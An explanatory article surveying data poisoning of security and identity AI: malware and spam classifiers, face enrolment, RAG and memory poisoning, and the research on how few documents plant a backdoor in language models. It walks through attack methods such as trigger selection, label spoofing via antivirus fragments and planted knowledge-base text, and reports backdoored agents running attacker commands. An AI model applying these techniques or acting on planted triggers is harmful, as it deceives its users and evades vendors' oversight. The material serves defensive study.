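# Can AI Tools for Security and Identity Checks Be Trusted to Avoid Poisoned Data?

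## What do these tools learn from and look up, and what is poisoned data?

Data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering data that an AI system will learn from or look up, so that the system makes the errors the attacker wants. Security and identity products are especially exposed because the people they guard against also supply much of their data. Vendors train malware detectors on malware, which criminals write, and a face check uses whatever pictures an applicant sends in. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the earliest known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted a program that generated detection signatures for computer worms.

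Two familiar products show where these tools get their data. The first is a phone app that rates messages and files as safe or dangerous. It may contain a classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, and a language model that answers the user's questions. The second is the identity check a bank runs when a new customer photographs a passport and takes a selfie. Software compares the two faces and decides whether they belong to the same person.

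Outside data enters these tools through the model's original training, its later fine-tuning, the stored records that faces are compared against, and the documents or memory the tool consults during use. These entry points differ in who can write to them and how long bad data keeps having an effect.

### Training on labelled samples

A classifier learns from labelled samples. A sample is a file, message or picture turned into a row of numbers, and its label is the answer attached to it, such as "malicious" or "harmless". During training, software runs the samples through the model, measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce that gap. After many rounds, the parameters define a boundary between the two classes, which the finished model uses to classify unlabelled samples. Training treats every label as correct, so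 a wrong label shifts the boundary just as a right one does.

For malware, the labels mostly come from other security products. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, describe how they built a public benchmark of more than 3.2 million files. They took files that people had submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans uploads with about 70 antivirus products. They turned each file into 2,568 numbers, which record such things as its size, the details of its digital signature and the presence of any of 76 telltale text patterns. They based the labels on a new scan at least 30 days after a file's first submission, which gave antivirus companies time to catch up with new malware. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it and malicious if five or more did, and discarded the rest. For the malicious label, they counted only products without known business ties, so that one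 engine sold under several names was not counted more than once. No step requires a human analyst to open the file.

Anyone whose file ends up in such a collection has added to the training data. An outsider usually cannot choose the file's label, because the antivirus products supply it. NIST calls poisoning under this restriction a clean-label attack, and gives the realistic example of an attacker who submits files to a threat-intelligence platform. Large security companies also gather files from their customers' devices and exchange them under sharing agreements, as Joyce and colleagues note, so a planted file can reach a vendor without being submitted to it directly.

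A bad sample affects a model for as long as that model is in use. Deleting the file after training does not change the model's parameters, so the vendor has to train again without it. If the file stays in the collection, the next version of the model learns from it too. An attacker may need only a few such files.

### Fine-tuning and borrowed models

Another company probably did the initial training of the language model in the phone app. NIST describes the common arrangement, in which a developer pre-trains a general model on text from a wide range of internet sources and other firms adapt it. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on specialised examples, which here might be old scam messages paired with correct verdicts. Developers may also ask people to rate the model's answers, then adjust the model to favour the kinds of answers that score well.

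Different people contribute at each stage. Some large pre-training datasets are in effect lists of web addresses, and a person who buys a lapsed domain on the list can put new content at the old address. Fine-tuning examples and ratings may come from many people, any of whom could be hostile. If the vendor trains on its users' "this is spam" and "this is safe" reports, the users are contributors too. The company that supplied the starting model had more power than any of these contributors because it controlled the model's parameters. Starting models circulate as checkpoints, which are saved copies that others can download and build on, and an attacker can offer a malicious one. NIST treats that case separately, as model poisoning.

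Fine-tuning a model on clean data does not reliably remove what it learned earlier. A vendor that builds on a supplier's model may therefore inherit a fault and keep it through several rounds of its own careful training, until the vendor replaces the underlying model.

### The enrolled template

The face check also depends on a trained model, which converts a picture of a face into numbers, and everything above applies to that model. Its other input is an enrolled template, the stored record of a person's face, voice or fingerprint that later checks use for comparison. When a customer enrols, the software stores the template without learning from it. At the next login, it computes how similar the new picture is to the template and accepts the customer if the similarity passes a fixed threshold.

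At the first visit, the tool has no template yet, so it uses the photo on the identity document instead. IDEMIA's *Biometric verification methods*, the documentation of one commercial product, describes a service that captures a portrait from a video stream, then checks that it comes from a live person and that the face matches the one on the document. The first of these checks, called a liveness check, tests whether the camera faces a real person and not a photo, mask or recording. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a liveness check from providers that follow them and compare faces remotely.

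Whoever enrols supplies the data for this record, and that person may be an impostor. NIST warns of attackers who insert forged video between the camera and the comparison software, and it requires providers to guard against collusion by their own staff. If the provider stores an impostor's face under the victim's name, the impostor passes every later check because the software compares the impostor's face with itself, while the victim fails. Other customers notice nothing because the fault affects only one record.

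The false template lasts until somebody deletes or replaces it. NIST requires a public deletion process and a default retention period but does not specify the period's length. It also requires providers to send a notice to the person's validated address after a successful identity check. The notice, which would be the first sign of trouble for many victims, must explain how to dispute the check.

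### Documents and memory

A language model's parameters contain no information about a scam that appeared this morning, so many tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model fetches documents and then answers from them. The collection of documents it fetches from is called the knowledge base.

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of retrieval. Software cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, scores every passage by its similarity to the question, and keeps the k highest-scoring passages. It then puts the selected passages and the question into the prompt, the text that the language model reads. Some systems re-rank the candidates with another model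 before this step.

This simplified example has three documents and k = 2. Each vector has two numbers, roughly representing "parcels" and "payment fraud", whereas real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more. The phone's owner asks whether a text message demanding a parcel fee is genuine, and the question becomes the vector (0.6, 0.8). The tool scores each document by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. For document A, whose vector is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

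| Document | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: the courier's notice that it never requests fees by text | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| B: a consumer agency's warning about fake fee messages | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 |
| C: a community page with depot opening hours | (1, 0) | 0.60 |

A and B enter the prompt, and the model has good grounds for calling the message a scam. Now suppose that anyone can edit the community page, and an outsider rewrites it to say that the courier has begun collecting fees by text. Its vector moves to (0.6, 0.8) and its score rises to 1.00, so the top two are now C and A. The agency's warning drops out, although nobody changed it, and the prompt now contains one true statement and one false one. This can happen because the score measures only closeness of subject, not whether a statement is true.

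Who can write to a knowledge base depends on where its owner collects the texts. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists people who edit Wikipedia, post false news or run malicious websites, and insiders with access to a company's private files. None of them needs access to the model. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planted document can affect one query after another, across sessions. The owner can remove the document without retraining anything, which in principle makes it the easiest kind of poison to clean up, but copies elsewhere can remain after the original is deleted.

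Assistants increasingly also save facts and preferences in a memory that carries over from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) describes how outsiders can add entries to this memory. A link can open the assistant with a request already filled in, a document or web page can contain hidden text, or a user can paste in a prompt that somebody else wrote. The entry then affects later answers until the user finds and deletes it. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 businesses, each meant to make an assistant remember the business favourably, though the effect varied between assistants.

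The US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI includes *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which covers poisoning of the current conversation as well as the saved memory. In the form MITRE calls *Thread*, an instruction planted in a conversation lasts for the rest of that conversation. It may persist over several sessions and, in a shared service, may affect several users.

### What the attacker wants

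NIST classifies attacks that poison training data by the attacker's aim. An attacker may want to make the tool worse overall, which NIST calls an availability attack. For example, the phone app might make so many mistakes on ordinary messages that its owner switches it off. This is the crudest kind of attack and the easiest to notice, because the usual measures of accuracy fall.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants only one file, or fake messages in one courier's name, to pass as harmless while everything else works normally. A vendor that tests the app on thousands of ordinary samples may therefore see no change.

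The remaining aim is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. A poisoned face matcher might identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as one chosen customer, but judge all other faces correctly. To use a backdoor, the attacker has to plant poisoned samples before training and present the trigger afterwards. The samples don't need false labels, and the definition in MITRE's *Poison Training Data* covers attacks whether or not they change the labels.

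Attackers who poison knowledge bases have the same aims. Xu and colleagues describe planted documents that change the answer to one known question, documents that are retrieved only when a query contains a trigger, and documents that make the system refuse to answer.

### Evasion and prompt injection

Poisoning is easy to confuse with evasion, in which the attacker disguises an input to a model that nobody has tampered with. Researchers have used glasses for both. In one line of work that NIST cites, they printed eyeglass frames with a pattern computed to fool an existing face-recognition system. In another, they poisoned the training data so that the system would react to ordinary objects such as sunglasses and earrings. The wearer may look much the same on camera in both cases, but cleaning the training data would not stop the evasion attack, because that attack doesn't rely on poisoned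 data.

Prompt injection is planted text that contains instructions for the model. It works, NIST explains, because a language model receives instructions and data through a single channel, so a sentence in a fetched web page can take effect as if the user or developer had typed it. A page telling the assistant to approve every message from a certain number is an injection, while an edited page stating that the courier collects fees by text is a false fact. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and classes its own false but purely declarative documents as poisoning. The distinction matters in practice because detectors can identify injected instructions with high accuracy, as Zou and colleagues observe, but a plain false statement contains no instruction to detect.

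Attackers can plant false information and malicious instructions in a knowledge base by the same means, so the two overlap. MITRE's definition of *RAG Poisoning* includes both, and NIST lists the poisoning of knowledge bases under indirect prompt injection, its term for instructions that arrive through outside material. Xu and colleagues classify attacks by the point at which the attacker first acts, so they count a document planted before retrieval as poisoning even if it contains instructions. An assistant's memory makes the two even harder to separate. For example, a link may instruct an assistant to remember a website as a trusted source, which the assistant then saves as a false fact.

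### How to count the errors

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the poisoned system gives the answer the attacker wanted. Zou and colleagues compute it over a set of target questions, each with a wrong answer chosen in advance. If the system gives the chosen answer to 40 of 100 questions, the rate is 40%. Any other wrong answer counts as a failed attack. For a backdoored classifier, the attempts are inputs that contain the trigger. The rate depends on what the experimenters assume the attacker can already do. Zou and colleagues assume the attacker can insert texts into the knowledge base, so their rate measures the chance of success after that step and doesn't account for how hard it is to get in.

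Vendors of identity checks report false acceptance, the share of fraudulent attempts that the system lets through, and false rejection, the share of genuine attempts that it turns away. For automated document checks, NIST allows up to 10% of each. It is stricter about comparing two faces, allowing at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons between different people and one false non-match in 100 comparisons of a person with themselves. A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more rightful customers. Malware scanners involve the same trade-off between missing dangerous files and blocking harmless ones.

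These figures describe how a system performs when its records are accurate. A face matcher can meet the one-in-10,000 limit in every test and still admit an impostor whose own face is on file under the victim's name, because the impostor's face does match the record.

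## How much poisoned data does it take to corrupt a trained model?

The amount depends on the attacker's goal. To make a model generally worse, an attacker has to poison a certain share of its training data, so a larger dataset requires more poisoned samples. Planting a backdoor in a language model seems to take nearly the same number of poisoned samples regardless of the dataset's size.

### The classical limit

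Computer scientists worked out a limit on general damage long before large language models existed. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, imagined a learner that receives labelled samples one at a time. Most samples are genuine, but with a fixed probability an adversary replaces the sample with anything at all, choosing both the input and its label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the right answers. The learner has to produce a classifier whose error rate on genuine inputs stays below a target, written ε, however those inputs are distributed. Kearns and Li proved that no learning method can guarantee this unless the malicious share of the data is below

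ε / (1 + ε).

For a target of 1%, the limit is 0.01 / 1.01, or about 0.99%, which is one sample in 101. In a collection of a million samples, about 9,900 planted ones are enough to void the guarantee. Collecting more data doesn't help if the malicious share stays the same, and neither does using a better algorithm.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose that 99% of genuine files belong to a common type that is known to be harmless, and 1% belong to a rare type. The rare type is either all harmless or all malicious, and the learner has to find out which from the labels. The adversary submits a rare file with the wrong label at every opportunity. Out of every 101 samples, on average, 99 are common files, one is a rare file with the right label and one is a rare file with the wrong label. The learner would receive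 the same mixture if the truth were the other way round, so it can only guess. A wrong guess misclassifies every rare file, which gives an error of 1% when the target was below 1%.

Kearns and Li also showed that a learner can come close to this limit. For the finite families of classifiers they studied, a learner that picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training examples will succeed if there are enough samples and the malicious share is below ε/4, which is 0.25% for a 1% error target. However, finding that classifier may take impractically long.

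Much of the adversary's strength comes from choosing the inputs. Diochnos shows that if the adversary can change only labels, and only on randomly picked samples, learning remains possible even when nearly half of the labels are open to tampering. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) notes that the limit applies when the inputs can follow any distribution, including the worst case, and studies restricted cases in which a learner can tolerate more.

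The limit has little bearing on backdoors because it concerns the average error rate over naturally occurring inputs. Kearns and Li remark that a classifier can in effect ignore extremely unlikely inputs, since they add almost nothing to this average. Inputs with a secret trigger are among these. If one ordinary file in ten million happened to contain the trigger, a backdoor that worked every time would add at most 0.00001 percentage points to the error rate. A malware detector could meet its 1% target and still pass every file that the attacker had marked. Since the theorem gives no figure for how much poison a backdoor needs, researchers have had to find out by experiment.

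### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on language models usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need more poisoned text to corrupt them. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest test of poisoning during pretraining.

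Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model size and data amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions and repeated each version with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

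Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the phrase appeared, then produce nonsense. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them.

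To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and calculated the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a fair choice among 20 options. Random tokens have a far higher perplexity than normal prose. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded by that point.

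With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens in each case, so they made up a smaller share of the data as the models grew:

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
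| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, an attacker would have needed 260 million tokens to poison the largest model, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The timing of the effect also suggests that the number of poisoned documents is the deciding factor. In Anthropic's published charts, the two largest models behaved normally until they had processed roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, after which the trigger's effect rose steeply. For the smaller models, halving or doubling the clean text left the turning point in about the same place. But with 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model changed last and ended with about half the effect of the others, whereas with 500 the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

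A plausible explanation is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to weaken the link between the phrase and the gibberish. For general damage, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the rise in a model's perplexity on clean text approximately follows a power law in the poisoned share of its training tokens, so each doubling of the share multiplies the damage by about the same factor. Adding clean text lowers that share and therefore does reduce general damage, as in Kearns and Li's theorem.

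### Density, order and fine-tuning

To check that the result did not depend on gibberish, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published checkpoint halfway through its training, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor had similar success rates in runs that had processed the same number of poisoned samples, whatever the share.

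The attack needed slightly more poisoned samples when many of them fell into the same batch, a group of samples that together produce one update of the model's parameters. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so putting many poisoned samples in one batch wastes some of them. The stage of pretraining mattered little. With the same learning rate (the size of each update), four fully poisoned batches were enough whether the researchers introduced them about a quarter of the way through, halfway through or almost at the end.

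In the fine-tuning experiments, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the number of poisoned samples needed. A formula the team fitted to these results implies that a training set 100 times larger would require only three or four more poisoned samples, though they caution that other formulas could fit similarly well. They also planted the German-language backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Its success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples.

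The amount of poisoned data needed depends on the training settings. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, changing the learning rate raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90. In the Llama experiments, the timing of the poisoned samples also mattered, and spreading them evenly through fine-tuning worked best. Putting them at the end worked if there were about 100 or more, but failed when the learning rate shrank towards zero as training finished. Putting them at the beginning was mostly ineffective because of the clean training that followed.

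### Persistence under clean training

Vendors usually train a model further after the stage at which an attacker could poison it, so it matters how much of a backdoor survives that training. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly. In one run, five poisoned batches out of about 143,000 left a backdoor that still worked part of the time when pretraining ended. The clean text also made the backdoor harder for testers to discover by accident. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, but these false alarms soon became rare.

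Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more. In Llama, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero after about 100,000 clean samples when all the poisoned samples came before the clean ones. Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia.

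This is good news for a vendor whose later training happens to oppose the backdoor, as ordinary safety training would oppose one that makes a chatbot obey harmful requests. But the researchers knew they had to correct the model for answering in German. A vendor that doesn't know its scam checker favours messages containing a certain phrase cannot choose its training examples as well.

Two studies from 2026 followed poison from pretraining into later stages and found opposite effects of model size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then turned them into agents, models that carry out actions on a computer. The later training used only clean data, in three stages: imitating good examples, learning from people's preferences and earning rewards for completed tasks. The backdoor, which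 made the agent run a command of the attacker's choice, survived all three stages and did so better in the larger models. It was hard to detect straight after pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the format agents use to act, and it emerged only during the clean fine-tuning.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a simpler bias, a preference for one company over its rival, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, but a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The two studies differ in planted behaviour, measurement method and range of model sizes, so they do not settle how persistence changes in commercial models, which are far larger.

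### Harder behaviours and larger models

The figure of 250 documents comes from an easy case, making a model produce gibberish. Gibberish could disrupt a service, but an attacker who wants a security tool to approve something dangerous needs a specific wrong answer. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that insert faulty code or bypass safety rules. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small by 2026 standards, and none of the models in the gibberish tests received the safety training that a commercial model does.

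The newer experiments suggest that harder behaviours need more poisoned data. In one version of their attack on the 4-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 documents. The backdoor worked on 20% of test prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the success rate fell to 1.4% in a single training run. Every model in the study trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data.

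*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) did separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data, in fine-tuning. It tested a backdoor that makes an agent take an unauthorised action, training a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even with datasets so small that 750 would have been almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of examples again mattered more than the share, but the threshold was roughly ten times as high as for switching GPT-3.5 Turbo to German. Chance played a large part near the threshold, where four runs with the same mixture of data ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

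The share of poisoned data still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successfully poisoned models also took the unauthorised action in response to ordinary requests, where a tester could notice it. More clean data did not stop the attack, but it did help hide the backdoor.

No study in this group has shown that the requirement stays constant at the scale of today's leading models. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, because attacks succeeded more often on larger models throughout their range, but they lacked the resources to check. They add that many developers now follow pretraining with a phase of training on high-quality data, and nobody knows how that affects whether a backdoor persists.

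### Getting the documents in

Souly and colleagues placed the poisoned documents in the training data themselves, but a real attacker has to get them past the software that collects and filters web text. Graf and colleagues studied attackers who post comments on public web pages, and estimate that about 0.13% of attempts would end up in a training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final data.

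The kind of poison also matters. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues simulated this step, it removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. Gibberish attacks, which gave the clearest laboratory result, may therefore be among the easier to remove in practice.

Anthropic argues that publishing the 250-document result helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers must choose their poisoned data first and defenders can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Defenders also need to know that a small, fixed number of documents can be enough, or they may design defences that look only for large amounts. The result is less useful to attackers, Anthropic says, because their main obstacle was already getting material into the training data, and someone who could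 guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

The argument about timing is sound as long as somebody inspects the data, but the argument about access is weaker. The study did not compare one very long page with 250 separate documents, and the results on density suggest that how poison is spread over training can matter. Needing fewer documents also directly helps an attacker who relies on luck. At Graf and colleagues' rate of inclusion, an attacker would have to try about 120 million pages to place 155,000 documents, but 190,000 pages to place 250. They judge that automated commenting could reach the lower figure.

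### Models that make security decisions

The closest test so far involves a classifier that screens requests to a chatbot. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model to flag questions that could help someone cause biological harm. They added a few harmful questions that contained a trigger and were labeled "harmless". About 32 of these were enough to make the classifier pass nearly every harmful question with the trigger, whether the training set held roughly 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. In a version based on one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, the classifier passed 67 of 100 harmful test questions after training with 32 poisoned examples, and all 100 after training with 128. Each amount was tested in only one training run.

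A scam checker that a vendor builds by fine-tuning a language model on labelled messages has much the same design, so collecting more clean messages would probably not be enough to prevent a backdoor. Spot checks would also be unreliable. If 32 of 33,000 samples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random will find about one on average, and will find none more than a third of the time. In the experiment, poisoning sometimes made the classifier easier to fool with other disguised questions, which might alert a tester, but in some versions the effect was small enough to escape notice.

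The attacker in this experiment was an insider who could edit the training set and choose the labels. Bowers and colleagues did not test the harder, clean-label case, in which an outsider can submit samples but not choose their labels. They also did not test whether poison in the pretraining data of a supplier's model would affect a security classifier that someone else later built on it. They measured robustness with fixed sets of attacks, so human testers who adapt their methods might have found more weaknesses. Researchers have measured the necessary doses separately for face matchers and for malware detectors that work from file features, because these are different kinds of model. All of these results come from laboratory experiments, not from poisoning a security product that customers were using.

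## Can malware and spam detectors be poisoned through the samples they collect?

Yes, researchers have done it in the laboratory. They have made a spam filter useless by poisoning 1% of its training mail, and have planted backdoors in malware detectors with a few dozen files. The attacks that needed the least poisoned data were experiments in which the attacker knew a great deal about the detector. Attackers have also tried to poison real services, but public accounts of those attempts don't show that a product got worse.

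### Why vendors take files from strangers

A good malware detector needs more training files than a vendor can vet itself. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) puts the number at tens to hundreds of millions. Harmless software is especially hard to cover, since it includes custom programs, old versions of popular ones and copies built with different compilers. Vendors therefore buy labelled files from threat feeds, which are shared streams of reports and samples, and from public platforms such as VirusTotal. Malware also keeps changing, so vendors have to collect new files and retrain, which gives attackers another chance to poison the data each time.

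Most of the labels come from antivirus engines, which rely heavily on signatures, meaning fingerprints or byte patterns of earlier malware. A trained detector instead weighs many features of the whole file. The engines may therefore label a file malicious because of one small fragment, even though the features the detector learns from are those of a harmless program. Some antivirus firms also copy each other's verdicts, so agreement among engines is weaker evidence than it seems.

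Spam filters are just as exposed, because anyone can send the mail they learn from.

### The attack on SpamBayes

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 and 1, where a high score is evidence of spam. Suppose the training mail contains S spam messages and H legitimate ones, and a word appears in s of the spam messages and h of the legitimate ones. The word's raw score is

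H × s / (H × s + S × h).

For example, suppose a filter learns from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "invoice" appears in 20 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. The word's score is about 0.17, which makes a message containing it look more legitimate. An attacker then sends 101 messages that contain the word, and the filter's owner correctly files them all as spam. The word is now in 121 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.54. The filter classifies each message as legitimate, spam or unsure by combining the scores of its most telling words, so genuine invoices become more likely to land in the wrong folder.

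Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter's training data with messages containing tens of thousands of words, taken from a dictionary or from online discussion groups. When they added 101 of these messages to 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep it. Users who switched it off would then receive all the spam.

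They also tested a narrower attack, in which a company tries to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The attacker guesses words the bid will contain and sends spam full of them. With 300 attack messages added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targeted messages.

The attacker didn't need to falsify any labels, because the attack messages really were spam. But the attack added much more text than the 1% figure suggests. At 2% of the messages, the version based on discussion groups contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail, so an owner who checked message lengths might have noticed the attack.

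### Backdoors with correct labels

An attacker who wants malware to go undetected needs a less noticeable method. Severi and colleagues proposed planting a trigger in harmless programs and submitting them to the platforms where vendors collect samples. The engines correctly label these programs harmless, and the detector learns to treat any file with the trigger as harmless, including the attacker's malware. *RAMP* (2026), a later study of the same problem, describes such clean-label attacks as stealthier but much harder to carry out than attacks that use false labels.

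The trigger here is a combination of ordinary file properties, or features, each set to a particular value. Severi and colleagues chose the features using SHAP, a method for explaining a model's predictions. SHAP divides each prediction among the features, giving positive numbers to those that push it towards "malicious" and negative numbers to those that push it towards "harmless". The researchers ignored the signs, added up each feature's numbers over all files, and picked the features with the largest totals, because these influence the predictions most.

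They then chose a value for each feature. Rare values make strong triggers because few genuine files contradict the link the attacker wants the model to learn, but they also make the poisoned files stand out. For a stealthier trigger, the researchers picked the feature and value most typical of harmless files, kept only the files that had that pair, and repeated the search among those. The resulting combination therefore already occurred in genuine harmless software.

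They tested the attack on EMBER, the benchmark that Joyce and colleagues later rebuilt. They poisoned 6,000 files, or 1% of the training set, using a trigger of eight features out of 2,351. A detector based on decision trees then caught less than 3% of the malware that carried the trigger, though it had caught all of these files before the poisoning. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

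That attacker could change any feature, which is unrealistic because the altered programs must still work. Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that their tool could alter freely in arbitrary Windows programs without breaking them. They also simulated a much weaker attacker, who could change only those features and used the stealthier trigger. This attacker had access to a fifth of the training data and had to develop the attack on a substitute model. The attack reduced detection of the marked malware by about 11% when 1% of the training data was poisoned, and by about 40% when 4% was.

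A retest on newer data suggests that the choice of files to poison matters as much as the trigger. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) applied three of Severi and colleagues' rules for choosing trigger values to Windows files from EMBER2024, again with 1% poison. When the triggers were placed in randomly chosen harmless files, only 7% to 16% of the malware carrying the trigger escaped detection. When they were placed in harmless files that resembled malware, 72% to 99% escaped. Such files lie close to the model's boundary between harmless and malicious, so the trigger has more influence on how the model learns to classify them.

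Utomo and colleagues also ran a standard outlier filter over the training data. It found every poisoned file made with the two strongest older rules. But one of their own rules, which favours values that occur together in real files, reached 99% success, and the filter found only about 10% of its poisoned files. They changed rows of numbers and did not build working programs, so the results show that a detector can be poisoned this way but not how easily a criminal could do it.

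### Label spoofing

In all of these backdoor attacks, the files carry the labels they deserve. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Trust under siege*, found a way for an outsider to obtain false labels without access to the vendor's systems. They call it label spoofing, and it works as follows:

1. The attacker takes a harmless Android app and adds a small, inactive fragment that many antivirus engines recognise from known malware. The app works as before.
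2. The attacker uploads the app to a sharing platform, where the engines recognise the fragment and report the app as malicious.
3. Companies or researchers who collect training data from the platform accept the verdict and add the app to their malware samples.
4. The software that turns apps into features ignores the part of the app that holds the fragment. The detector therefore learns from the features of an ordinary harmless app with the label "malicious".

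To check the labelling step, Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Its engines flagged all 160, and on average 13 of the 62 engines flagged each app. As a control, the researchers submitted 20,284 apps they had taken apart and reassembled without adding a fragment, and no engine flagged any of them. They had uploaded the 160 altered apps with a notice that they were made for research, and later had them deleted.

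Whether 13 detections are enough depends on the collector's threshold. Joyce and colleagues' rule of five or more would probably count such an app as malware. The original EMBER collection of Windows programs required at least 40. A threshold that high would exclude the app, but it would also exclude new malware that most engines don't yet recognise.

The researchers simulated the rest of the attack to avoid contaminating public data. They used about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and trained on 80% of these. They tested five detectors, which between them used three published ways of turning an app into features, and trained each one ten times. The table gives the average share of malware each detector caught when set to raise a false alarm on one harmless app in 1,000.

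| Detector | No poison | 1% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, permissions and system calls | 60% | 57% | 23% |
| Boosted decision trees, same features | 85% | 84% | 72% |
| Neural network, same features | 55% | 43% | 8% |
| Random forest, sequences of calls | 60% | 56% | 41% |
| Random forest, map of function calls | 68% | 66% | 56% |

With 1% poison, or 328 apps, four of the five detectors lost less than four percentage points, and even the neural network's loss was smaller than the typical variation between its runs. Lan and colleagues overstate these results when they describe 1% as enough for a denial of service. The damage is clear at 20%, but an attacker would need more than 6,000 altered apps to reach that share.

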